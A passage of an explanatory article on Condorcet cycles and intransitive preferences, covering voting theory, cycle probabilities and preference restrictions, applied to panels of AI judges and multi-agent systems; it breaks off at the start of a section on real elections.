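# Condorcet cycles and intransitive preferences in the combined choices of AI agents

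## Rankings, transitivity and how AI agents choose together

A Condorcet cycle occurs when majority votes form a loop, so that a group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, the eighteenth-century French mathematician who described it, and it can arise even when each member's own ranking of the three options is consistent. The members can be AI agents, since developers now build systems in which several agents work on the same question and a rule combines their answers into one. Such an agent is usually a language model (a program that learned from large amounts of text how to continue a prompt) with an assigned role and sometimes tools such as a web browser. Deciding whether a group of these agents has preferences, and whether those preferences are consistent, requires some older ideas from economics and philosophy.

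### Preference and ranking

*Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) treats a person's preferences as the answers she would give to a long questionnaire. For every pair of options x and y, she picks one of three statements: I prefer x, I prefer y, or I regard them as equally desirable. Her answers give only the direction of each preference, not its strength.

The notation x ≽ y means "x is at least as good as y". A person's preferences are complete if, for every pair of options, x ≽ y or y ≽ x (both hold when the person is indifferent). They are transitive if x ≽ z whenever x ≽ y and y ≽ z. So someone with transitive preferences who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Preferences that are complete and transitive form a ranking of all the options from best to worst. A ranking may contain ties, though most examples in voting theory leave them out.

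Either condition can fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) mentions a person who cannot say whether she prefers the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda, so her answers are incomplete. Transitivity fails most visibly in a loop, and three options whose pairwise results form a loop are called a cyclic triple. Transitivity can also fail without a loop of strict preferences. For example, a drinker might compare 1,000 cups of coffee, the first with no sugar and each of the others with one more grain than the last. If she cannot taste a one-grain difference, she calls every neighbouring pair a tie, yet she may clearly prefer the cup with no sugar to the cup with 999 grains, in which case no ranking fits her answers.

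With finitely many options, anyone who has a ranking can write it as numbers. Economists call this numbering a utility function. It gives each option x a number u(x) such that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y. One way to build it is to give 1 to the lowest options, those that every other option is at least as good as, then remove them, give 2 to the lowest of the remaining options, and continue until none are left. If a person prefers a to both b and c, is indifferent between b and c, and prefers both to d, then d gets 1, b and c get 2, and a gets 3.

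The only step that could fail is finding a bottom option, meaning one with nothing strictly worse. If we start from any option and keep moving to a strictly worse one, transitivity prevents us from returning to an option we have left, so with finitely many options we must eventually stop. In a cyclic triple we never stop, because each option is better than one of the others. No utility function can represent such a cycle, because it would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A). Dean (2015) notes in *Choice, Preferences and Utility* that the converse also holds, so a preference on a finite set has a utility function if and only if it is complete and transitive.

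Only the order of the numbers matters, so 900, 5 and −17 would describe the same preferences as 3, 2 and 1. Osborne and Rubinstein also stress that a person who has a utility function need not consult it. The function shows only that her preferences could have come from such numbers.

### Attributing a preference to a language model

That last point makes the vocabulary usable for machines. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, without reference to mental states. Most economists did not accept so strict a definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. For language models, however, something close to it is the cautious option.

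Researchers usually measure a model's preferences by forced choice. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed models two at a time as Option A and Option B, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and allowed only a letter as the reply. They presented each pair in both orders and pooled the replies, because a model's answer can change with the order of the options or from one sample to the next. On this approach, a model prefers x to y if it picks x more often than y across such prompts, and it has a ranking if its picks are consistent with a single ordering of the options.

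Some of the completeness comes from the prompt, which has no option for "equally good" or "I cannot compare these", so indifference has to appear as a roughly even split between the choices. A model can also fail to choose. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measures this with a completeness index, the probability that the model's output is one of the options offered.

Researchers disagree about how much more to infer from the choices. Mazeika and colleagues conclude from the coherence of the choices that models have value systems in a meaningful sense. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) draw a much weaker conclusion from their own test, in which models picked the worse of two moral violations. They argue that a model cannot have been ranking the values at stake if no ordering fits its choices, but that even choices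 that fit an ordering may have come from a process with no moral content.

The weaker reading seems safer. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that a single ranking per topic predicted seven models' forced choices on pairs left out of the fitting, with a mean accuracy of 0.944, but, as its title indicates, the same preferences did not work as incentives. Dean points out that a person's choice is evidence of a preference only if we assume that the person takes the best option available. A shopper who buys a bottle of wine has not inspected the whole shop, and a language model may pick an option because it came first. A good fit also doesn't settle whether there is one ordering or several, since *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds patterns in choice probabilities that no single ordering with random error explains.

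The theorems of voting theory take rankings as inputs and hold regardless of where the rankings came from.

### Judges, panels and ensembles

A judge is a language model asked which of two options or outputs is better. In an example from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), two chatbots answered a question about what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, and then a follow-up asking for three ways this affects daily life. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the chatbot that gave three clear examples to the one that repeated itself, and explained why. On another question, GPT-4 reversed its verdict when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. Favouring an option for its place in the prompt is called position bias. As a conservative remedy, the researchers asked twice, once in each order, and recorded a tie if the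 verdicts disagreed. This removes one source of error but adds ties, which can also break transitivity, as in the coffee cup example.

A panel uses a rule to combine the choices of several judges or agents into one result. The hope is that different models make different mistakes. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, found that a panel of smaller models from different families outperformed a single large judge at less than a seventh of the cost. But Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine leading models from seven families tended to fail on the same items when judging how one sentence bears on another, so their nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones.

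An ensemble is a set of models whose outputs are combined by a fixed rule. Every panel with a fixed rule is therefore an ensemble, but an ensemble's outputs can also be plain numbers. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*, built an ensemble in which each agent ranked all the answer options to a multiple-choice question. Their software then applied one of several voting rules to the profile, which is the list of all the agents' rankings, to get an ordering for the group.

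### Three ways to combine agents

The simplest method is plurality voting, in which each agent votes for its favourite answer and the answer with the most votes wins.

Another method is to vote on every pair of options. The full set of results is called the majority relation. Agents can either compare each pair separately or submit rankings, which show their preference on every pair. Ten options require 45 separate comparisons, and 500 options require 124,750. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the basic unit, a panel in which each judge answers A, B or tie and the majority decides. *LLMAdBench* (2026) runs such a vote with eight judges. A vote on one pair does not yet give a majority relation. A loop can appear only if the panel compares all three pairs among the same three options.

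The remaining method is to average scores. Each agent gives each option a number, and the option with the highest average wins. Averages are numbers, so they always put the options in an order without cycles. The drawback is that the size of the scores now matters. Suppose two agents give A a 6 and B a 5, while a third gives A a 1 and B a 9. B wins by 6.33 to 4.33, although two of the three agents scored A higher.

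Combined scores also depend on the type of average used. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultation, takes the median of three judges' scores so that one unusually strict or lenient judge cannot skew the result. On two of its scoring dimensions, using the mean instead would have changed more than half of the three-judge scores by over 0.05.

Hybrid methods can hide a cycle. *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes a common one, which averages the judges' probabilities for each pair and then fits a model that gives every option a single strength. If the averages favour A over B, B over C and C over A, all by two to one, the fitted strengths are equal and the user sees a three-way tie.

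Most multi-agent systems never get as far as comparing pairs. Zhao and colleagues surveyed 52 of them and found that most either let one designated agent decide or used plurality voting. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, likewise found that the majority of systems rely on a majority vote, a judge or a consensus, and generally return a single answer. (His search ended in February 2025, so newer systems may differ.) One answer per agent is too little to reveal a cycle. Take two groups of seven agents with these rankings, best option first:

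| Number of agents | Group one | Group two |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, C, A | B, A, C |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B |

If each agent names only its favourite, both groups report three votes for A, two for B and two for C, and A wins. In group two this result is sound, since A beats both B and C by five votes to two. In group one A beats B and B beats C, each by five to two, but C beats A by four to three. The tally of favourites doesn't show that a majority in group one prefers C to the winner. Losing this information may hardly matter for an arithmetic problem with one right answer. It is more worrying when the options are plans or policies and the lower places in the rankings express real disagreement.

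### Two separate questions

Whether each agent's preferences are transitive is a separate question from whether the group's are. A researcher can test an agent by collecting its choices on every pair in a set of options and looking for loops, but to test the group, she needs every member's choices and the rule that combines them.

Individual people often violate transitivity. Osborne and Rubinstein report on an online questionnaire with 36 comparisons among nine holiday packages. Of about 1,300 respondents, only 15% never violated transitivity, and the median respondent violated it on 6 of the 84 possible triples. Two of the packages differed only in the order their features were listed, and that alone led many respondents to violate transitivity. These results concern individuals and don't establish how the same people would vote as a group.

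Under majority voting on pairs, the group can be transitive or cyclic whether or not every agent is transitive. When all the agents hold the same ranking, for example, both the agents and the group are transitive. Transitive agents can also form a cyclic group, as in group one above, and three agents are enough for this. If the agents are three copies of a judge whose preferences form a cycle, the majority relation contains the same cycle.

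Finally, a group may be transitive even when some or all of its agents are intransitive. Suppose three judges each follow the order A, B, C, D with one exception. One judge puts C over A, another puts D over B, and the last puts D over A. Each judge now has a cyclic triple, but the other two outvote each exception, so the majority ranking is A, B, C, D. Wasson and colleagues found a similar pattern within single models. They gave each of five models 12 sets of moral choices, and the more frequent choices on each pair fit a ranking in only 36 of the 60 sets. When they averaged each model's 12 sets, the results fit a ranking for four of the five models. For three of those four, the averaged ranking matched none of the model's separate sets.

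## How majority voting turns consistent rankings into a cycle

A Condorcet cycle requires at least three agents and three options. McLean (2019) gives the standard example in *Precursors to Public Choice*. Agent 1 ranks the options A > B > C, agent 2 ranks them B > C > A, and agent 3 ranks them C > A > B. The agents then vote on each pair of options.

| Vote | For the first option | For the second option | Result |
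|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | Agents 1 and 3 | Agent 2 | A wins 2–1 |
| B against C | Agents 1 and 2 | Agent 3 | B wins 2–1 |
| C against A | Agents 2 and 3 | Agent 1 | C wins 2–1 |

So A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. No option beats every other in pairwise majority votes, so there is no Condorcet winner. If the panel picks A, two of the three agents would rather have C. If it picks B or C, a majority would also prefer another option. Schwartz, in *Cycles and Social Choice*, calls every choice from such a cycle unstable under majority rule, because some voters always have the power to replace it with an option they like more.

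The loop appears because a different majority decides each pair. Each agent is in the majority for two pairs and in the minority for the third. No agent agrees with all three results, because a ranking cannot contain a loop. Two agents could not produce the loop, because a majority of two requires both to agree, so each would need cyclic preferences.

The same reasoning limits how large the majorities can be. An agent with a ranking can be on the winning side in at most two of the three votes in a loop. With n agents, the three winning sides add up to at most 2n votes, so at least one of the majorities is no larger than two thirds. The example above reaches this limit.

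### Llull and Condorcet

People proposed elections by pairwise vote long before anyone is known to have described a cycle. Ramon Llull, a Catalan mathematician and Christian apologist, designed several such elections for the medieval church. Hägele and Pukelsheim (2001), in *Llull's Writings on Electoral Systems*, translate three of his texts. In the earliest, which they date to before 1283, sixteen members of a church community elect a prelate from among themselves, which requires 120 pairwise votes. For each pair, the two candidates leave the hall, the others state under oath which of the two is worthier, and the winner gets a dot. The candidate with the most dots is elected. If candidates tie, the others vote again between them, and if the tie remains, they draw lots.

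Llull probably didn't know about cycles. None of the three texts describes one. With three candidates, a cycle would give each of them one dot, and his rules would treat it like any other tie. Hägele and Pukelsheim argue that Llull wanted to discover God's choice, which he took to be unique, rather than combine people's opinions.

They also estimate that the 120 votes would have taken 10 to 20 hours. In a text dated 1 July 1299, Llull proposed a quicker method in which the winner of each vote faces the next candidate, so nine candidates need only 8 votes instead of 36. But McLean and London (1992), in *Ramon Lull and the Theory of Voting*, point out that this method can't detect a cycle, because the voters skip most of the comparisons. (If there is a cycle, the order of the votes can also determine who wins.)

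Condorcet described the problem in his *Essai* of 1785, a book of 495 pages about the probability of majority decisions. Barnett (2020), in *The French Connection*, translates his first example, which has 60 voters. Written out as rankings, it looks like this:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 23 | A, B, C |
| 17 | B, C, A |
| 2 | B, A, C |
| 10 | C, A, B |
| 8 | C, B, A |

A beats B by 33 to 27, B beats C by 42 to 18, and C beats A by 35 to 25. Five of the six possible rankings appear here in unequal numbers, so a cycle can arise without the symmetry of the three-agent example.

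Condorcet called this a "contradictory system". The Oxford mathematician Lewis Carroll introduced the word "cycle" about a century later. Condorcet still supported pairwise voting. He thought the contradiction indicated that the voters' opinions were uncertain, and he proposed accepting the results with the largest majorities first and ignoring any weaker result that conflicts with them. In his example this keeps B over C and C over A and drops A over B, so B wins, although A has the most first places. He also observed that contradictory systems can't arise if a result counts only when its margin is a third of the votes, or two thirds against one third. This is the limit derived above, although strictly the margin has to be more than a third, as the three-agent example shows.

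### McGarvey's theorem

In 1953 David McGarvey proved that majority voting can produce any pattern of pairwise results. For every possible combination of wins and ties between pairs of options, some group of voters with transitive rankings would produce exactly those results.

The proof gives a recipe for building the profile. It uses two agents for each pair in which one option should win, as *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (2017) notes. To make x beat y, add agents with these rankings:

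- x, y, then all the other options in some order;
- all the other options in the reverse order, then x, y.

Both agents prefer x to y. They disagree on every other pair, so their votes there cancel out. For example, the first agent ranks x above any third option z, while the second ranks z above x. They also rank the options other than x and y in opposite orders. The two agents therefore give x a two-vote lead over y and change no other margin. Adding two such agents for each desired majority preference produces the whole pattern, and pairs that should tie need no agents.

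For the loop in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the recipe gives six agents:

| Desired result | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | A, B, C | C, A, B |
| B beats C | B, C, A | A, B, C |
| C beats A | C, A, B | B, C, A |

These are two copies of the three agents we started with, and each option now wins its vote by four to two. *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (2022) describes another way to build a profile. The method starts with one agent for every possible ranking, so all pairs tie. Then, wherever *a* should beat *b*, it swaps the two in each ranking that has *b* first and *a* second. With three options, this produces the same six agents.

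McGarvey's recipe needs up to n(n−1) agents for n options, or 90 for ten options. *Tournaments determined by three and five voters* (2026) credits Stearns with reducing this to n+2 in 1959, or 12 for ten options. Erdős and Moser showed in 1964 that the number needed grows only in proportion to n/log n.

A panel of AI judges may have only three or five members, which limits the patterns of pairwise majority results it can produce when there are many options. Previous work showed that three voters can produce every tie-free pattern on up to seven options, but not every one on eight. Three judges comparing seven outputs could therefore return any tie-free set of pairwise results, even if every judge is consistent. More recently, in *Tournaments not inducible by five voters*, Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026) used a computer search to show that five voters can produce every tie-free pattern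 on up to twelve options, and they found patterns on 22 options that five voters cannot produce.

The recipe chooses rankings specifically to create the pattern, so it shows that the pattern can occur but not how often real agents hold such rankings.

The same mathematics applies when AI agents are the options and people are the voters. Leaderboards commonly give each agent a single score, which hides any cycle. In *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) object to using a single score when voters have different preferences. They instead look for a set of winning agents, which can contain more than one agent when there is no Condorcet winner.

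### Telling a cycle from similar results

A tie can also leave a panel without a Condorcet winner, as Electowiki's *Condorcet method* notes. For example, if one agent ranks the options A, B, C and another ranks them C, A, B, both prefer A to B, but they split on the other two pairs. A isn't a Condorcet winner because it only ties with C. As with the cups of coffee, the ties keep the results from forming a ranking, but there is no loop because the only win is A over B. An odd number of agents without ties in their rankings can never split evenly on a pair, but three such agents can still form a cycle.

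If no pair ties and there is no Condorcet winner, the majority preferences must contain a cycle. Every option loses to at least one other, so repeatedly moving from an option to one that beats it must eventually lead back to an earlier option.

The reverse does not hold, because a cycle can exist below a Condorcet winner. Consider these three rankings:

| Agent | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, D, B, C |
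| 2 | B, D, C, A |
| 3 | C, D, A, B |

D beats each of the other options by two votes to one, although no agent puts it first. Among the other three, A still beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The panel can choose D if it needs only one option, but the loop becomes a problem if it also needs a runner-up or if D becomes unavailable. Counting only first choices would give D no votes and produce a three-way tie between A, B and C.

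A plurality winner may also lose pairwise votes when there is no cycle. Suppose three agents rank the options A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, B, A. A has the most first places, with three, but loses to both B and C by four votes to three. B beats C by five to two, so the majority ranking is B, C, A, which is consistent. Plurality voting has nevertheless picked the option that four of the seven agents put last. Jean-Charles de Borda, a French military engineer, made this complaint about plurality voting to the Royal Academy of Sciences in 1770, according to McLean and London.

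An inconsistent individual is harder to spot, because the vote totals may match those of the three-agent example. In the next panel, agent X prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so it has no consistent ranking. Agent Y ranks them A, B, C, and agent Z ranks them C, B, A.

| Agent | A against B | B against C | C against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | A | B | C |
| Y | A | B | A |
| Z | B | C | C |
| Majority | A, 2–1 | B, 2–1 | C, 2–1 |

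Y and Z vote opposite ways on every pair, so X decides all three votes and the panel's majority preferences form the same cycle as X's. Both panels have cyclic majority preferences, but only this one has an inconsistent member. A developer could reasonably respond by retesting or replacing X. In the three-agent example, every agent is already consistent, so there is no faulty agent to fix. The developer can't distinguish the two cases from the vote totals alone and needs to see how each agent voted.

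### Why a larger panel may still be cyclic

Condorcet's *Essai* also contains his jury theorem, a famous argument for large groups. The theorem concerns questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. If each juror is more likely to be right than wrong, and the jurors err independently, the majority of a large enough jury is almost certain to be right. This does not show that a larger panel would get rid of a cycle.

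Adding more agents won't break the cycle if the new agents have the same mix of rankings as the old ones. Suppose we make 100 copies of each agent in the three-agent example. A now beats B by 200 votes to 100, B beats C by 200 to 100, and C beats A by 200 to 100. Each winner still gets two thirds of the votes, but its lead has grown from one vote to 100. This can easily happen with AI agents, since a developer can run the same three models many times. If each model gives the same ranking every time, the extra runs add votes without changing which option wins each pair.

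Adding enough agents with different views can break the cycle. In the original panel of three, adding two agents with the ranking A, B, C is enough, because A then beats C by three votes to two and the majority ranking becomes A, B, C. The panel of 300 would need 101 such agents.

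## How likely a cycle is and what rules it out

The chance of a cycle depends on how the agents' rankings are distributed, so any estimate of it has to assume a distribution. The usual starting point is a model in which the agents' preferences have nothing in common. We can then ask how much agreement it takes to make cycles rare.

### When every ranking is equally likely

In the impartial culture model, each voter independently picks a ranking at random, with every ranking equally likely. Three options allow six rankings, so three voters can form 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 equally likely profiles.

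With three voters and three options, 12 of the 216 possible profiles are cyclic, or 5.6%. For A to beat B, B to beat C and C to beat A, each of the three results needs at least two votes, which makes six in total. A voter with a ranking can agree with at most two of the results, so all three voters must agree with exactly two, and each must dissent on a different pair. Only the three rankings of the standard example (ABC, BCA and CAB) do this, and there are six ways to assign them to three voters. The reverse loop accounts for the other six cyclic profiles.

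Under this model, a larger group is slightly more likely to have a cyclic majority preference. The chance is 6.9% with five voters and 8.2% with 15, and it approaches 8.8% as the number of voters grows.

To derive the limit, record +1 if a voter prefers A to B and −1 otherwise, and do the same for B over C and for C over A. Any two of these numbers agree in two of the six rankings and differ in the other four, so their correlation is (2 − 4)/6 = −1/3. By the central limit theorem, the three margins of victory in a large electorate approximately follow a normal distribution with the same correlations. For three such variables with mean zero and pairwise correlation r, the chance that all are positive is 1/8 + (3/4π) arcsin r. Doubling this to include the reverse loop, and setting r = −1/3, gives

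chance of a cycle → 1/4 − (3/2π) arcsin(1/3) ≈ 0.0877.

Guilbaud first calculated the limit in 1952, as Harrison-Trainor notes in *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (2020). If the three votes were independent, the chance of a cycle would be 1/4, since two of the eight possible patterns of results are cycles. The actual chance is much lower because each voter ranks the options. Someone who prefers A to B is more likely than not to prefer A to C as well, so an option that wins one of its votes tends to win the other.

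The likelihood of a cycle depends on how the random electorate is drawn. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) randomly drew the share of the population holding each of the six rankings, instead of drawing each voter's ranking separately. About 6% of these populations had cyclic majorities.

*On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (Sauermann, 2022) shows that some distributions make a Condorcet winner much less likely than impartial culture does, although some authors have suggested that impartial culture is the worst case. For example, suppose every voter picks at random from only three rankings: A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Three voters then form a cycle whenever they pick three different rankings, which happens in 6 of 27 cases, or 22%. With more voters the cycle becomes almost certain, because on average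 two thirds of them prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

### More options, fewer winners

The chance of no Condorcet winner rises quickly with the number of options. The table shows this chance under impartial culture, calculated from the probabilities that Harrison-Trainor collects.

| Voters | 3 options | 4 options | 5 options | 6 options | 7 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
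| 3 | 5.6% | 11.1% | 16.0% | 20.2% | 23.9% |
| 5 | 6.9% | 13.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% | 29.6% |
| 15 | 8.2% | 16.4% | 23.5% | 29.5% | 34.6% |
| Limit for many voters | 8.8% | 17.5% | 25.1% | 31.5% | 36.9% |

With ten options, the limit is 49%. The number of options matters much more than the number of voters. Adding a fourth option to three doubles the chance in every row, while going from three voters to an unlimited number adds only about three percentage points in the first column.

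In *Kelly's Conjectures on Condorcet Winner Probabilities for Odd Electorates*, Kim and Shin (2026) proved that adding two voters to an odd number of voters strictly lowers the chance of a Condorcet winner when there are at least three options. They also proved that adding an option strictly lowers that chance when the number of voters is odd and at least three.

The assumption that every ranking is equally likely also helps explain why cycles become more likely with more options, since even a popular option has more chances to lose. If each voter gives every option a random score between 0 and 1 and ranks the options by score, every ranking is equally likely. Suppose three voters all give option A a score of 0.8. Each voter scores a random rival below that 80% of the time, so A beats the rival in a majority vote with probability 0.896. Once A's scores are fixed, its contests with different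 rivals are independent, so A beats both of two rivals with probability 0.80, but all of nine rivals with probability only 0.37.

The chance of a Condorcet winner approaches zero as the number of options grows. Sauermann's result implies that, with three voters and many options, this chance is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of options, so quadrupling the options roughly halves it.

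### A winner with a cycle below it

With three options and no ties, a cycle occurs exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. With more options, a cycle can also occur among the options that a Condorcet winner beats, as in the earlier example with option D, so cycles are more common than the lack of a winner. For four options and a very large electorate, Harrison-Trainor's figures imply a 17.5% chance of no winner and a 26.0% chance of at least one cycle. For five options, the chances are 25.1% and 47.3%.

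If no pair of options ties, we only need to check sets of three, because any longer cycle includes three options that form a cycle themselves. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. Repeating this step shortens any longer cycle to three options.

The number of triples grows much faster than the number of options, from 120 triples for ten options to 161,700 for 100. Under impartial culture, the majority preferences of three voters form a cycle on any given triple with probability 1/18, so an average of about 6.7 triples are cyclic with ten options and nearly 9,000 with 100.

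Liu and colleagues proved that a cycle somewhere becomes almost certain as the number of options increases. Their options are language model responses and their voters are people who compare them, but the mathematics would be the same for AI judges. The theorem requires at least three voters who draw strict rankings independently from the same distribution. Under impartial culture, the chance of no cycle among n responses is at most c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, so it shrinks exponentially as n grows.

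With three voters and 300 responses, a cycle is almost certain under impartial culture. We can divide the responses into 100 separate triples, and the voters' rankings within one triple are independent of their rankings within the others. Each triple avoids a cycle with probability 17/18, so all 100 avoid one with probability (17/18)^100, or about 0.3%. The chance of a cycle is therefore at least 99.7%, since triples that mix responses from different groups can only raise it.

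The theorem also covers the Luce model, in which some responses are better than others and each has a positive weight. To draw a ranking, a voter picks the top response with probability proportional to its weight, removes it, and picks again from the rest in the same way. If three responses have weights 3, 2 and 1, the one with weight 3 comes first half of the time. When it does, the one with weight 2 comes second two-thirds of the time. The theorem holds as long as the weights stay between two positive bounds that don't change with the number of responses. This excludes cases in which the differences in quality keep growing as responses are added. The constants now depend on the bounds and the number of voters.

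Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models, which give each response a single score and are used to train language models, can't fully capture human preferences. They are right that no set of scores can reproduce a cycle, for the same reason that no utility function can. But a single cycle among hundreds of responses is enough for the theorem, and that cycle may involve only poor responses that nobody would choose. The theorem doesn't establish how many pairs the best available scores would get wrong. A second result in the same work is more troubling for anyone who needs to pick one response, because under the same model with bounded weights, the chance that a Condorcet winner exists also tends to zero.

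Both results keep the number of voters fixed while the number of responses grows. If we fix the responses instead, and their weights all differ, adding voters makes cycles unlikely. The heavier response in each pair has a better than even chance of getting any given vote, so the majority relation of a large electorate will almost certainly follow the order of the weights. We should therefore expect cycles when a small panel compares hundreds of similar outputs, but not when a large panel compares a few clearly different ones.

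### What a common ranking does

We can calculate exactly how much agreement reduces the chance of a cycle in a panel of three. Suppose each agent copies the ranking A, B, C with probability one half. Otherwise it picks at random from all six rankings, including A, B, C.

If two or three agents copy, a majority of the panel holds the same ranking and decides every pair, so there can't be a cycle. If nobody copies, the chance of a cycle is 1/18, as before. If exactly one agent copies, the chance is still 1/18. A cycle then requires one of the other two agents to rank the options B, C, A and the other to rank them C, A, B, which happens in 2 of 36 cases.

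A cycle is therefore possible only when at most one agent copies. The probability of this is one half, so the overall chance of a cycle falls from 1/18 to 1/36, or 2.8%.

If each agent copies with probability q, the chance of a cycle is (1 − q)²(1 + 2q)/18. Weak agreement barely lowers this chance for a panel of this size. It is still 5.4% when q is 10%, and falls to 0.16% when q is 90%.

Even weak agreement makes cycles unlikely if the panel is large enough. On any pair, an agent votes with the common ranking with probability q + (1 − q)/2 = (1 + q)/2, which is above one half for any positive q. As the panel grows, the majority becomes almost certain to follow the common ranking on every pair, so the chance of a cycle tends to zero. For n agents and three options, that chance is at most 3e^(−nq²/2) by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent votes. When q is 0.5,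 51 agents are enough to bring the bound below 0.6%. When q is 0.1, it takes 1,000 agents to bring it down to about 2%.

The Mallows model, another common model of agreement, has the same limit. It also has a reference ranking, but a voter's ranking is less likely the further it is from the reference. The distance d is the number of swaps between neighbours needed to turn one ranking into the other. For example, A, C, B is one swap from A, B, C, and C, B, A is three. The probability of each ranking is proportional to e^(−ρd), where ρ measures how strongly voters lean towards the reference. When ρ is zero, the model is the same as impartial culture. According to *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (Caizergues, Durand and colleagues, 2025), for any positive ρ, the probability that the favoured option is the Condorcet winner tends to 1 as voters are added.

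These results hold only if the agents lean towards one ranking, since a larger panel with the same even mix of rankings as the standard cycle still produces a cycle. The calculations also assume that agents depart from the common ranking independently, but Kohli's nine judges tended to fail on the same items. The common ranking doesn't have to be correct, because a mistake that all the agents share prevents a cycle just as well.

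### Options along a line

Agents can disagree strongly about which option is best and still be unable to form a cycle. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black described the best-known case, called single-peaked preferences. The options lie on a line, and each agent likes them less the further they are from its favourite in either direction. All agents must use the same order along the line, but their favourites can be anywhere on it.

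For example, suppose five agents must decide whether to test a program for 1, 2, 4 or 8 days before release:

| Agent | Ranking of test lengths, in days |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 4, 8 |
| 2 | 2, 1, 4, 8 |
| 3 | 4, 8, 2, 1 |
| 4 | 8, 4, 2, 1 |
| 5 | 8, 4, 2, 1 |

Agent 3's favourite, 4 days, is the middle one when the agents' favourites are ordered from shortest to longest. Agents 3, 4 and 5 vote for 4 days over either shorter test, and agents 1, 2 and 3 vote for it over 8 days. It is therefore the Condorcet winner, although only one agent puts it first.

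The same reasoning works for any odd number of agents with single-peaked rankings. The median agent prefers its own favourite to any option on the left. Every agent whose favourite lies further right also prefers the median agent's favourite to that option, because the option is further from their own favourite on the same side. Together these agents make up a majority. The same argument with left and right swapped covers options to the right.

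This gives us a winner, but we also need to rule out cycles among the other options. If we remove the winner, the remaining rankings are still single-peaked along the same line, so one of the remaining options beats all the others. Repeating this step puts all the options in order. In the example, the majority ranking is 4, 8, 2, 1. With an even number of agents, some pairs may tie, but a loop of strict majorities is still impossible.

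With three options on a line, single-peakedness means that no agent ranks the middle option last. An agent that wanted either a full test or none, and thought a short test was the worst option, would violate this condition. In the standard three-agent cycle, each option comes last for one agent, so no arrangement of A, B and C on a line makes all three rankings single-peaked.

For ten options in a fixed order along a line, the single-peaked condition excludes all but 512 of the 3,628,800 possible rankings.

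### Value restriction

In 1966 the economist Amartya Sen found a more general condition, called value restriction. A profile of strict rankings satisfies it if every set of three options contains an option that no agent ranks first among the three, or that no agent ranks second, or that no agent ranks last. Single-peaked rankings satisfy it because, of any three options, the one between the other two on the line is never ranked last. Value restriction doesn't require a line, and the kind of agreement can differ between sets of three.

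Value restriction prevents cycles because any cycle would violate it. Suppose that majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one member, so some agent must prefer both A to B and B to C, which gives the ranking A, B, C. In the same way, some agent must have the ranking B, C, A, and another must have C, A, B. In these three rankings, every option comes first once, in the middle once and last once, so the profile violates value restriction.

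Suppose seven agents are deciding whether to cancel a project (A) or continue it under one of two plans (B and C). Their preferences aren't single-peaked. Every agent ranks cancelling either first or last.

| Number of agents | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | A, B, C |
| 1 | A, C, B |
| 2 | B, C, A |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Each option comes last for at least one agent, so the rankings aren't single-peaked along any line. But no agent puts A in the middle, so the majority must rank A either above both B and C or below both, and A can't be part of a cycle. Here three agents put A first and four put it last, so A loses to both B and C by four to three. B beats C, also by four to three, and the majority ranking is B, C, A.

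If three agents strictly rank three options, a cycle occurs exactly when value restriction fails. It fails only if every option appears in every position across the three rankings, which happens in 12 of the 216 possible profiles. Single-peakedness is stricter and holds, for some order of the options, in only 168 of the 204 profiles without a cycle.

In a larger group, either condition can fail without causing a cycle. We saw that adding two agents with the ranking A, B, C breaks the standard cycle. The original three agents are still in that panel of five, so it still violates value restriction. Since one unusual agent can break either condition, neither is likely to hold exactly in a large and varied group. (In the theory of voting, limiting the rankings in this way is also one of the standard ways round Arrow's impossibility theorem.)

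### Why human elections rarely produce cycles

The largest recent study of real elections found almost no cycles. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, examined 212 parliamentary and 41 presidential elections in 59 countries between 1996 and 2021. They used national surveys in which 424,413 people rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale, because ballots rarely show a full ranking. They turned each person's ratings into a ranking, treating equal ratings as ties, and calculated the result of every pairwise vote.

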